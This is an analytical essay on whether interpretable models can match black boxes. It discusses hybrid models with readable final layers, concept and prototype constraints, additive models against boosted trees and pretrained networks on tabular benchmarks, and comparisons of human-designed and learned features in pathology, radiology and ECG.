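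Their encoders also show a limit to the sample-size argument. A network trained on a large collection of other images has already learned features, so the new task doesn't have to supply the examples for learning them. A clinic with 200 photographs can therefore use a pretrained network instead of relying on a dermatologist's measurements or training a network from scratch. Human features help most where no such collection exists or where its images look nothing like the clinic's.

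### Do people have to understand the columns?

A serious objection to reading the rotation test as evidence about meaning is that the test detects whether separate columns carry separate signal, which doesn't depend on whether a reader understands them. If someone replaced every column name in a hospital's records with a code such as V17, nobody could understand a single column, but every result would stay the same because no algorithm in the test uses the names. Grinsztajn and colleagues kept some datasets with hidden column names, as long as the columns were clearly of different kinds.

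Defenders of the view can answer that the two properties usually have the same cause. People tend to measure one thing at a time, and they name quantities that seem to make a difference by themselves. Age, for example, has its own column because doctors noticed that it matters by itself. Separate signal is the property that matters for accuracy, because it lets a short formula over a few columns come close to a complicated one.

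This answer seems right about accuracy, but it uses "meaningful features" to mean both that a simple model can predict well from the features and that people know what the features represent. Features can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a bank might publish an anonymous table in which five coded columns predict default almost perfectly. A five-line scoring system would then be as accurate as any black box, but nobody outside the bank could interpret it, because they couldn't tell whether a column labelled V17 was income or postcode.

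Pixels show that sensitivity to rotation isn't enough either. A convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels, so randomly mixing all the pixels of an image would badly hurt its accuracy. Grinsztajn and colleagues themselves compare the natural columns of a table to those of an image. But in an image, unlike in a table, no small set of pixels is very informative about the answer by itself.

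The reverse case is the table of chess endgames, where Rudin's 2019 and 2025 conditions conflict. A given square for the white king may be winning or losing depending on where the other pieces stand, so a column that anyone can check carries little signal on its own, much like a pixel in the ring. Here the argument from interactions supports the 2025 condition. The rotation experiment can't settle the conflict, because Grinsztajn and colleagues left out datasets whose outcome follows exactly from the columns, mostly games such as chess and poker.

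## The view that a readable final layer only moves the opacity

The readable final layer of a hybrid model can be as short as a scoring system, so anyone can follow the last step. Sceptics object that if nobody knows what the network's features stand for, as with the bank's column V17, following that step explains little and the hybrid is as opaque as the network inside it.

### Following the arithmetic without knowing what it is about

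Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

Simulatability depends mostly on a model's size. A linear model with enough terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so Lipton argues that being linear does not by itself make a model interpretable. People's patience also varies a lot. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions one case where 41 rules seemed overwhelming and another where a user analysed 29,050.

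Decomposability depends on whether the features are meaningful. Lipton writes that it disqualifies some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features", and this applies however short the formula is. A weighted sum of ten such features is simulatable, because a person could compute the prediction by hand, but it is not decomposable, because they could do so without understanding what the features mean.

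A model that is too large is easier to make understandable than one with obscure features. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that nobody can take in a huge decision tree, but a person can still read the one rule that applies to a given patient. They think that a sparse linear model loses its interpretability when it is built on complex embeddings, and that no kind of reasoning about it helps much. Any smaller part of that model still consists of obscure features.

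Ribeiro and colleagues also write that an interpretable model trained on word embeddings or on a network's image features "is still uninterpretable". They accept that interpretable models with a few carefully engineered features sometimes match the accuracy of black boxes. In other cases, they would keep the black box and explain its predictions one at a time, in terms that people know. Their method, LIME, varies an input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. For the sentence "This is not bad", it gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although the network it was explaining used sentence embeddings. That explanation holds only for very similar sentences. Rudin rejects such explanations because they can misdescribe the model, and Lipton also warns that they can mislead. So people who agree that learned features are the problem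 can still disagree about what to do.

Features that people design can also be hard to understand. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model that uses more than 400 features to score reports of child abuse from 1 to 20. People had picked the features and worded them in ordinary language. But when screeners saw how much each one contributed to a score, most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse. Features that nobody chose or named are unlikely to be easier to understand than these.

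### Ordinary networks already have a simple last layer

The design of ordinary networks gives the sceptics a more general argument:

1. Almost every deep classifier ends with a weighted sum of its features.
2. If a readable head were enough to make a model readable, almost every deep classifier would be readable.
3. Nobody can follow an ordinary deep classifier.
4. So a readable head is not enough, and any readability that a hybrid has beyond that of an ordinary network must come from its features.

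One objection to the second step is that the usual final layer is too big to be readable. In a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories using 2,048 features, that layer has about two million weights. But it is easy to make the layer smaller. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of such a network and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on its weights. About 20 features per category were enough for good accuracy. The version they studied in detail was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the original. If a readable final layer were all that mattered, anyone could make this image classifier readable while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. The smaller layer leaves people with fewer features to examine, but that helps only if they can work out what those features are.

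The final sum can be this simple because the earlier layers have already turned the input into features that make the categories easier to separate. Alain (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the features at each layer of a network. The deeper the layer, the better a weighted sum of its features separated the categories. All the classifiers had the same simple form, so the improvement came from the features.

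Suppose that a hybrid model for skin spots has this head:

score = 2.1 × unit 417 − 1.3 × unit 88

If unit 417 has the value 3 and unit 88 has the value 1, the score is 6.3 − 1.3 = 5. A reader can check the subtraction but not whether unit 417 should have been 3 for this photograph. If the feature were an age, a nurse could check it by asking the patient.

Researchers may be able to find out what unit 417 responds to, for instance by collecting the images that activate it most, but people may have no word for it. It might be a brown edge, except where there is hair to its left. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2025 review, warns that features can still seem "inscrutable or gerrymandered" to someone who knows what they track and how. Units near the output aren't reliably easier to understand either. In the experiments of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability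 in Vision Models* (2023), a unit's position in the network was a poor guide to how well people could interpret it.

The weights can be misleading too. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor can spot that problem because she knows who gets vaccinated, but she has no such knowledge about units 417 and 88. If the two units always had the same value, weights of 0.8 and 0 would give exactly the same predictions as 2.1 and −1.3, because both pairs add up to 0.8. She then couldn't tell from the minus sign whether unit 88 counts against a diagnosis. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several ways in which additive models can fail to have a unique set of curves, and urges restraint in calling them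 interpretable.

The argument applies to *ComFe* (2024), which calls its method an interpretable head for vision transformers, a common type of image network. The method can leave the original network frozen, in which case the network's features are no more readable than before. The head is itself a small transformer that computes further quantities before it gives an answer. Whether the whole model is easier to understand depends on whether people can understand those quantities.

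### What a split model can still offer

Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may be unable to follow how a network gets from an image to a feature, but they reply that she may still be able to look at the image and check that the network found the right feature. They count such a model as *partially interpretable* because people can understand some of its calculation.

A nurse who reads a blood pressure of 150 probably doesn't know how the machine computed it, but nobody thinks this makes a stroke score unreadable. She can measure the pressure again with another machine, and that is what matters. Rudin and colleagues also say that interpretability is probably unnecessary when people can verify or change the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. By the same reasoning, the opaque part of a hybrid model would be acceptable if people could check its output,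 but they have no second instrument for measuring a unit such as unit 417.

Splitting the model lets people see how it weighs its features. If a skin model gave three points for an irregular border and one for a large diameter, a dermatologist could argue that diameter deserved more. She couldn't make that argument if the features were units identified only by number. The benefit is also small if the features determine most of the answer before the final layer weighs them.

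The split also leaves only the features to check, provided that the head receives no other input. Someone can test a border score against experts' ratings of photographs without tracing the network. But such a test is less conclusive than reading a formula, because it covers only a sample of photographs. A feature that is right on all 300 test photographs could still be wrong about 1% of the time. If 20 features were each wrong that often, independently of one another, about 18% of new photographs would have at least one wrong value. The clinic would also have to retest every feature if it bought a different camera.

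A person can also correct an intermediate value. If the network estimates a spot's diameter at 12 millimetres and the dermatologist measures 6, she can type in 6 and let the head recompute the risk. This helps only if she knows the true value and the head has learned to treat that number as a diameter. If the network's estimate also carried information about colour, replacing it would remove that information and might make the prediction worse. Correction also requires someone to look at the case, so a system that sorts a million photographs overnight gains little from it.

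### Four ways to constrain the features

All three benefits depend on features that people can recognise, and ordinary training does nothing to produce them. Designers therefore add constraints, mainly of four kinds:

- They can name the features by supervision. People label training images with concepts such as "irregular border", and the network learns to predict those labels first, as in a concept bottleneck model. Language models can now propose some of the names.
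- They can tie each feature to training examples, as prototype models do when they match a bird's wing to a wing in a training picture.
- They can restrict how much of the input each feature sees. *SIC* (2025) gives the example of BagNet, a patch model that classifies small pieces of an image separately and adds up the results.
- They can keep the features few and sparse, as Wong and colleagues did, so that a person has time to examine the ones behind any answer.

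Only the first of these gives a feature a name. A training example shows what a feature resembles, but not which aspect of the resemblance matters, such as colour, shape or texture. A patch shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and the entries in a short list may all be hard to interpret.

Designers can also combine the constraints. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) proposes that learned concepts should preserve the relevant information, be few with little overlap, and be immediately understandable to people. To preserve information, the method trains the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts. It uses sparsity to keep the concepts few and limit their overlap. To make each concept understandable, it shows a few training images that activate that concept most. This last part is more subjective, as the paper concedes, because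 only a person can judge whether a concept is understandable.

### Two tests for a hybrid

Whichever constraints its designers choose, a hybrid has to pass two tests before anyone can treat its features as the reasons for its predictions.

The prediction must use only the exposed features, meaning the ones that people get to see. Write c(x) for the values of those features on an input x, and f(x) for the prediction. Then for any two inputs,

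if c(x) = c(x′), then f(x) = f(x′)

If two photographs have the same feature values, the model must give them the same answer. But in an ordinary network, two inputs can match on the most important features and still get different answers. Wong and colleagues examined a language network that labels sentences as positive or negative. Using only its five most heavily weighted features, it was right 53% of the time, close to chance. Using only the other features, it was right 91% of the time, about as often as with all of them. Someone who read only the top five would have learned almost nothing about how the network decides. In the sparse version, accuracy was 90% with the top five alone and 51% with the rest.

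Some hybrids also leave a way around their named features. Rudin and colleagues note that one method for matching units to concepts keeps a group of unconstrained units for whatever information is left over. Self-explaining networks have a subtler gap, which is visible in the formula that *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives for them:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here each h is a concept and each θ is its weight. Because the weights also depend on x, two images with identical concept values can get different predictions. The explanations are meant to be stable, which limits how freely the weights can vary, but such images can still get different predictions.

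Each feature must also respond to what its name or picture represents, and to nothing else. A diameter score should rise when the spot gets larger and stay the same when someone puts a ruler beside it. Good accuracy on labelled photographs doesn't establish this, because if doctors usually include a ruler when they photograph large spots, a network can predict large diameters quite well by detecting rulers. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example from an ordinary image network in which one unit responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Someone who named that unit "dining table" would misread predictions about the buildings.

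A model can pass both tests without explaining its predictions. Suppose a designer takes an accurate black box for skin cancer, calls its output the feature "malignant", and adds a final layer that multiplies this feature by 1. The prediction depends only on the exposed feature, and the feature responds to malignancy, but a dermatologist who wants to check the feature has to make the whole diagnosis herself. A hybrid model helps her only if its features, such as the diameter of a spot, are easier to judge than the diagnosis.

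## Do readable models match the best on tables of meaningful variables?

In tables, people have already supplied the features, so the trouble with units 417 and 88 doesn't arise. A readable model and a black box can start from the same columns, and any difference in their errors is head cost. Its apparent size depends a lot on which black box one picks.

### Additive models against neural networks, 1998 to 2024

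Earlier reviews mostly compared neural networks with linear or logistic regression, which are less flexible than additive models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviews 143 papers, covering 430 datasets, that tried a neural network and an additive model on the same table of real data.

The researchers who ran those studies preferred the network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%. They called 9% a tie. On the rest they gave no clear verdict, often because they were interested in some third method. Since such verdicts are loose, Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores. For numerical outcomes their main measure was

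log(RMSE of the additive model / RMSE of the network)

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is roughly the typical size of a prediction error. A value of zero means a tie, and a positive value means the network did better. The values scattered widely around zero, and there was no consistent winner on the other two common measures either.

Networks tended to do better on tables with more rows and more columns, but this advantage shrank over time. On AUROC, additive models were ahead on small tables (up to 350 rows) until about 2017, and networks were slightly ahead on large ones (2,800 rows or more) until about 2015. In later studies, neither was clearly ahead at either size.

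This is weaker evidence of parity than it sounds. "No consistent winner" is compatible with large differences on individual tables, and even the averages are imprecise. The baseline case in the statistical analysis is a small engineering table from 2011 with few columns and a small network. For that case, the estimate and its standard error imply a 95% range from about a third less error for the additive model to nearly twice as much. Most of the unexplained variation was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper (76% for RMSE and 97% for AUROC). So the result depended heavily on who ran the comparison and how, which fits Rudin's complaint about uneven tuning.

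The networks were also a weak comparison. About 89% were plain multilayer networks, and 70% of those with a reported depth had a single hidden layer. Where the papers gave enough detail to work out a network's size, the median was 21 parameters, not counting the input layer, which is so small that the network is hardly a black box. The search for papers ended in November 2024, so it missed nearly all work on the pretrained models that now perform best on tables.

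### A benchmark with stronger opponents

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried to get the best performance from every type of model on the same tables. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. The datasets they removed included duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and tables with fewer than 500 training rows. The 51 include data on loan defaults, hospital readmissions, house prices and the strength of concrete.

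Most of the columns are quantities that a person could check, but there are exceptions. One table has nearly 1,800 columns, mostly numbers that describe molecules. An additive model of that table would have nearly 1,800 curves, more than anyone would read.

The main readable model in the benchmark is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), an additive model with terms for some pairs of features. Training cycles through the features many times, making a small correction to each feature's curve in turn. The benchmark includes no scoring systems, rule lists or small trees. These would presumably do worse than EBM on most of the tables because they are more restricted.

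The benchmark seems to have treated EBM fairly. EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, and the benchmark tried 200 random combinations from that range, as it did for most of the other models. It never enforced its one-hour limit per combination on EBM, which Erickson and colleagues say worked in EBM's favour. Several of them disclose that they also develop competing black-box models.

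The benchmark ranks models by *Elo*, a rating system from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. A random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) with default settings is set at 1,000 points as the reference point.

A second measure, *improvability*, takes the size of the errors into account. For one model on one table it is

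improvability = (model's error − lowest error of any entry) / model's error × 100%

and the benchmark averages this over all the tables. The error is 1 minus AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes and RMSE for numerical ones. For outcomes with three or more categories it is log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. An improvability of 20% means that the best entry on each table had, on average, 20% less error than this model.

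Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) print the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026 in *TabAbax*. It has 99 entries, and the pretrained model in 11th place is their own. Below, "tuned and ensembled" means trying many settings for a model and then averaging the predictions of several good versions.

| Entry | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, tuned and ensembled | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |
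| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Additive with pair terms | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | Network trained on the table itself | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| TabAbax | Pretrained network | 1,676 | 11.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The EBM entry is an average of many EBMs. When the outcome is a number, this average is still an additive model, with averaged curves. When the outcome is yes or no, averaging the predicted probabilities gives a model that is no longer additive in the log-odds. A tuned EBM without this ensembling has an Elo of 1,220 and an improvability of 21.2%, so the ensembling makes little difference to the comparison.

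### Losing often and losing by a lot

EBM is 157 points behind LightGBM, so it should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of tables. Kumo-Tabular is 703 points ahead of EBM and should beat it on about 98%, or all but one of the 51.

These percentages don't tell us how much accuracy EBM loses. A model could come second on every table by only a thousandth of a percentage point, a difference that wouldn't matter to a hospital or bank. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are competing, since each model has a single rating that has to fit its results against all the others. In the 2025 edition, LightGBM led EBM by 240 points, which implies that EBM loses 80% of the time, but that gap could have shrunk without either model changing.

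Improvability gives a better idea of the size of the loss, though averages over 51 tables convert only roughly into errors. EBM had about 4% more error than LightGBM in the October 2026 figures and about 7% more in the 2025 figures. It had about 20% more error than Kumo-Tabular. These percentages are relative, so a 4% increase turns an error of 10 into 10.4.

Suppose that on some table with a yes-or-no question, every entry did exactly as well as it did on the average classification table, and EBM's AUROC was 90. A weighted sum would then score 88.5, LightGBM 90.3, Kumo-Tabular 91.7 and the best entry 92.2. So switching from a weighted sum to EBM would gain about as much as switching from EBM to Kumo-Tabular.

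Whether 1.7 points matter depends on the decision. Here they cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 10% to about 8%, which could be worth a lot of money to a large bank. A doctor might give up that gain to be able to find a mistake in the curve for age.

Improvability slightly overstates how far any single model is behind, because it compares the model with whichever of the 99 entries did best on each table, and nobody could have known in advance which entry that would be. This is partly why even Kumo-Tabular has an improvability of 4.4%.

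A model's improvability can also rise because other models get better. EBM's rose from 14.4% in the 2025 edition to 20.6% by October 2026, and LightGBM's rose from 8.3% to 17.1%, most likely because newer pretrained models had lowered the best error on each table. Rudin wrote in 2019 that readable models often did as well as anything else on tables. Boosted trees were among the strongest alternatives then, and EBM is still fairly close to them.

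### Why EBM does worse on numerical outcomes

Of the 51 tables, 38 ask for a category (classification) and 13 for a number (regression). The two groups look quite different.

| Entry | Elo, classification | Improvability | Elo, regression | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
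| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |

EBM should lose to LightGBM on about 66% of the classification tables and 89% of the regression tables. On regression it even rates below a tuned and ensembled random forest, which has 1,183 points.

EBM's improvability percentages for classification and regression can't be compared directly because they refer to different kinds of error. The regression figure is lower (better), but the choice of scale alone can reverse that order. If the best entry's RMSE is 16.4% lower than EBM's, its squared error is about 30% lower. Comparing two models on the same kind of task is safer. EBM had about 3.5% more error than LightGBM on classification and about 7% more on regression.

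A possible explanation is that the outcomes in the classification tables are noisier. Many of these tables are about what people will do, such as whether a customer will leave a bank or an employee will look for a new job, and much of that depends on things nobody recorded. Several of the regression tables are about physical properties, such as the loudness of an airfoil, the strength of concrete and the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The columns in these tables come much closer to determining the answer, often in combination. For example, the sound an airfoil makes depends jointly on wind speed and the blade's size and angle.

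If this explanation is right, it supports Rudin's 2025 condition (noisy outcomes) over her 2019 condition (meaningful features), since wind speed is as meaningful as age. But 13 tables is a small sample, and the margin of error on EBM's regression rating extends about 190 points below it. Testing the noise explanation would require comparing tables with similar columns but different amounts of noise.

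### What pretraining adds

Kumo-Tabular and TabAbax are tabular foundation models, like the TabPFN of the rotation experiments. Cheng and colleagues describe how they built theirs:

1. A program invents a table. It draws a random network of causes and effects, in which each quantity is a random function of the quantities that cause it. It then makes some of these quantities into columns and one into the answer. If the answer can't be predicted from the columns, the program discards the table and tries again.
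2. The neural network sees the whole table except for the answers on some rows, and it learns to fill them in. Over about 550,000 training steps, with 64 tables in each, this comes to roughly 35 million tables.
3. The finished network fills in the missing answers of a real table in the same way.

A boosted-tree program that starts on a table of 800 patients has no prior information about what relationships in tables usually look like. A pretrained network was trained on millions of tables, so it can make better predictions from the same 800 rows. This is a gain in sample efficiency, like the one from good features in the bright-pixel example. It helps most when data are scarce, and 29 of the 51 TabArena tables have fewer than 10,000 rows.

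Cheng and colleagues tested how much the practice tables matter by changing only the program that generates them for TabICLv2, an existing pretrained model. On regression, this raised the model's Elo from 1,688 to 1,916, and changes to the network then raised it to 2,024. On classification, the network changes helped more, adding 64 points, compared with 12 from the better practice tables.

Some other pretrained models are also trained on real tables, which may include the ones in the benchmark. TabAbax was trained only on synthetic tables and still leads EBM by 422 points, and EBM's error is about 12% higher. So the lead of pretrained models over EBM doesn't depend on leaked test data, although the exact size of Kumo-Tabular's lead might.

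By the definitions used here, the whole lead is head cost, because the pretrained network gets the same human-supplied columns as EBM. But given how the network works, the lead seems to come more from learned features. The network first compares the columns with one another and compresses each row into a list of unnamed numbers. Then it compares the new row's list with those of the labelled rows. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study of several such models, which found that this last comparison is fairly simple and that many of the layers responsible for it contribute little, so most of the useful computation apparently goes into producing the lists. The explanation from learned features therefore applies, to some extent, even to tables whose features are all meaningful.

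The leaderboard also suggests what accounts for Kumo-Tabular's advantage over EBM. LightGBM can represent almost any interaction between columns but learns only from the table it is given, and it improves on EBM by a few per cent. Most of Kumo-Tabular's advantage therefore appears only with pretraining, and relaxing the additive form accounts for the smaller part.

It isn't clear how much of the larger part a readable model could recover. If pretraining mainly helps estimate the right curves from few rows, an additive model could benefit too. One could use the pretrained network to make predictions for thousands of made-up patients and fit an EBM to those predictions, or train a network to produce the curves directly. If pretraining mainly helps find interactions between three or more columns, an additive model with pair terms would benefit less, because it cannot express them.

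Noise may limit the advantage. The program that generates tables for TabAbax discards those with too little signal, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their model may do less well on real tables with weak signals. Rudin's best examples, such as predicting who will be arrested, use tables with weak signals.

### Better columns

Rudin's objection to comparisons on fixed datasets also applies to TabArena. Erickson and colleagues accept that feature engineering could raise accuracy and change the ranking of the models.

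Most repairs would also help a black box, as with the New York manholes, but some new columns help a simple model more than a complicated one. Suppose borrowers tend to default once their monthly payment exceeds 40% of their income. The payment depends on the size of the loan, the interest rate and the number of years, so the rule involves four columns. An additive model with pair terms can only approximate it, while boosted trees can get closer, given data on enough borrowers. But if the analyst adds a column for payment as a share of income, the rule becomes a step in a single curve, and both models can learn it easily.

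So a benchmark on tables as published probably overstates how much accuracy a careful analyst would lose by using a readable model after adding useful combinations of variables. The size of the overstatement would depend on how many such combinations people can think of. Bankers have had a long time to think of them for loans. Finding them for the critical temperature of superconductors would take a physicist, and the network may still find some that she missed.

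### When new cases differ from old ones

TabArena splits each table at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. A hospital that fits a model this year will use it on next year's patients, who may be older or come from a different district. Simple models might do relatively better on such data, since they are less able to fit patterns that hold only in the training data.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, tested this with CoGA²M, a new additive model that gives each feature a smooth curve and each pair of features a smooth surface. CoGA²M ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on TALENT, a collection of 300 tables with ordinary splits.

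The main experiment used 40 regression tables, each with a connected region removed from the middle of the data. The models were trained on the remaining data and tested on the removed region. A search program chose the regions, altering them step by step to make the predictions worse. The relationship between the columns and the outcome stayed the same, so only the missing cases made prediction harder.

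CoGA²M lost less accuracy than LightGBM when tested on rows from a gap in the training data instead of ordinary test rows, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). For example, if a table contains no patients between 45 and 55, a tree-based model predicts the same risk from 45 until some arbitrary age, then jumps to the risk at 55. A smooth curve changes gradually between the two, which is usually closer to the truth.

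But the advantage then comes from smoothness, which not all readable models have. EBM builds its curves from trees, so it would cross the hole in flat steps, much like LightGBM. A neural network can also be smooth without being readable. The experiment compared CoGA²M only with LightGBM, so we don't know how CoGA²M would do against the pretrained models that lead on ordinary splits.

A model can also lose less accuracy than another and still have the higher error. For example, one model's error might rise by 4, from 10 to 14, while another's rises by 5, from 8 to 13.

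Evidence from more natural kinds of shift suggests the opposite, though it doesn't include EBM. BeyondArena, a set of 142 tables on which Cheng and colleagues also report results, includes tables where the test rows come from later dates or from groups absent in training. The top 11 of its 41 entries are pretrained networks, and weighted sums rank near the bottom.

CoGA²M is also harder to read than the word "additive" suggests, because it has a surface for every pair of features as well as a curve for each feature. With 20 features, that makes 190 surfaces and 20 curves. The surfaces are there because Dimitriadis and colleagues found that curves alone did worse on every table they tried.

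The curves themselves can be hard to interpret. The usual remedy for a wiggly curve is to add a penalty for roughness during training:

(θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)², summed along the curve

Here the θs are the curve's heights at evenly spaced points. The penalty is zero for a straight line and grows with every bend. CoGA²M's design includes this penalty, but the researchers set its weight to zero, and some of the curves can bend at 64 points.

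EBM's curves have a similar problem because they consist of many small steps. If the curve for age shows a dip in stroke risk at 63, a doctor can't tell from the curve whether the dip reflects something about 63-year-olds or just chance in a handful of patients. She could smooth the curve by hand or merge ages into wider bands, but that might reduce accuracy. TabArena scores only accuracy, so making the curves more believable to a doctor wouldn't raise an EBM's score there.

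## How much do learned features add on images, sound and text?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy learned features add on images, sound and text, but not on a finished table. They describe the same cases once with quantities that people defined and once with features from a network, then compare the errors. Most of these comparisons come from medicine, where doctors had named measurements for scans and heart traces long before anyone trained a deep network on them.

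A difference in error can have causes other than the features. One model may have a better head, or the network may have learned from millions of other images before processing any from the patients. Using the same simple head on both sets of features rules out the first cause but not the second.

### Photographs, scans and tissue slides

Learned features have clearly outperformed designed ones on ordinary photographs since 2012. Until then, the best programs for recognising objects relied on descriptors that engineers had designed, such as counts of the edges pointing in each direction within a small patch. In that year's ImageNet contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a convolutional network made far fewer errors than these programs. Rudin and colleagues cite that network when they accept that neural networks lead on raw data. But the older programs' descriptors weren't meaningful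 features either, since nobody can look at a photograph of a dog and check thousands of edge counts. A model limited to quantities that a person could check would presumably have done even worse than those programs.

Tissue slides are a better test because pathologists already describe them by the cells they contain. Ndubuisi (2026), in *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, used slides from 284 breast cancer patients to predict how active four groups of genes were in each tumour. One set of features was 54 cell counts. Another was the 1,536 features of UNI2, a *foundation model* (a large network trained in advance on broad data so that others can reuse its features). The head on UNI2's features was a weighted sum with an L2 penalty, and the other features apparently got the same kind. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and measured activity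 in patients not used in training, so 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Group of genes | Tissue composition | 54 cell counts | UNI2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Cell division | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.513 |
| Basal | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.493 |
| Immune | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.561 |

Tissue composition is the share of the slide taken up by tumour, supporting tissue and dead tissue. For the basal genes it scored only 0.024 lower than UNI2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). UNI2 scored higher than the cell counts on all four groups, but only by 0.043 to 0.085, and with so few patients some of that may be due to chance too.

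The result also depends on the network. Three versions of DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary photographs, did worse than the cell counts on every group of genes. An earlier version of Ndubuisi's analysis used CONCH, a pathology network picked before all 11 candidates had been tested, and the cell counts beat it on the immune genes, 0.518 to 0.470. The order reversed when UNI2 replaced CONCH. So the gap between "human features" and "learned features" partly reflects the network's training data.

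In radiology, the human-designed features usually come from *radiomics*, in which software computes measurements from the part of a scan outlined as tumour. According to the review *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026), researchers still often combine these measurements with classical algorithms when they have few patients, although the values can change with how the scan was made.

Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, compared 105 radiomic features with features from three foundation models, using seven prediction heads. They trained on 338 lung cancer patients and scored each combination by the worse of its results in two groups of test patients, one from a separate collection. Radiomics had the best AUROC for tumour stage (72.2), while Curia, a foundation model trained on medical scans, had the best for lung cancer type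 (63.2). The two kinds of features performed about equally well for two-year survival.

These results don't clearly favour either radiomics or the networks. Radiomics had the highest median score on stage and survival, but it always had an outline of the tumour, whereas some of the networks' runs used the whole scan. Comparing the best runs instead gives the networks an advantage, because they had more combinations to try. A tie on survival is also weak evidence, because no method did well. The best combinations overall scored between 52 and 62 on survival, where guessing scores 50, and only 63 patients in the separate collection had usable survival data.

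The result for stage is easier to explain, because doctors assign the stage largely by the size of the tumour, which radiomics measures directly. Radiomics had an even clearer advantage in predicting whether the tumour was larger than a certain volume, but the researchers discount this result because the correct answers came from the same tumour outlines as the features.

These comparisons also count radiomics as human-defined, but human-defined features aren't always meaningful. Of the 105 features, 14 describe the tumour's shape and 18 its brightness. The other 73 describe texture, for example how often points of similar brightness lie next to each other. A doctor can check a diameter with a ruler but can't judge by eye whether a texture value of 0.31 is right. So even where radiomics matches a network, a model limited to features a doctor can check might not match it.

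Columns of data from outside the scan can matter more than either kind of image feature. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026) predicted whether head and neck cancer would spread to distant parts of the body, using a neural network to make predictions from the features in every case.

| Image features | AUROC without clinical variables | AUROC with clinical variables |
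|---|---|---|
| Radiomics | 71.8 | 77.2 |
| Foundation model | 70.7 | 79.1 |

Switching from radiomics to the foundation model changed the score by less than 2 points in either column. Adding the clinical variables raised it by 5.4 points in one case and 8.4 in the other. Radiomics with the clinical variables scored 6.5 points higher than the foundation model on the scan alone.

### Heart traces

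An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually from 12 angles called leads. Cardiologists have measured the waves and the gaps between them for about a century, so there are many good features defined by people to compare with learned ones.

Zvuloni, Read and colleagues (2022), in *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 2.3 million recordings from a Brazilian telehealth network. They computed measures of wave shape and heart rate variation for each lead, which with some clinical variables gave up to 557 features. They trained a random forest on these features and a deep network on the raw ECG trace. Neither model is interpretable, so the difference in their accuracy comes almost entirely from using computed rather than learned features.

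| Task | Score (100 is perfect) | Human features | Network on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose six rhythm and conduction problems | AUPRC | 92 | 91 |
| Predict atrial fibrillation within five years | AUROC | 86 | 87 |
| Estimate the patient's age | R² | 60 | 83 |

AUPRC is a score suited to rare conditions, and R² is the percentage of variation in age that the model accounts for. On average, the random forest's age estimates were off by 10.6 years and the network's by 6.3.

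Zvuloni and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that people designed the features over decades to diagnose heart problems, not to estimate a patient's age. In some cases a feature is nearly the diagnosis itself. Sinus bradycardia, for example, is a slow but otherwise normal rhythm, so a model given the heart rate has little left to learn.

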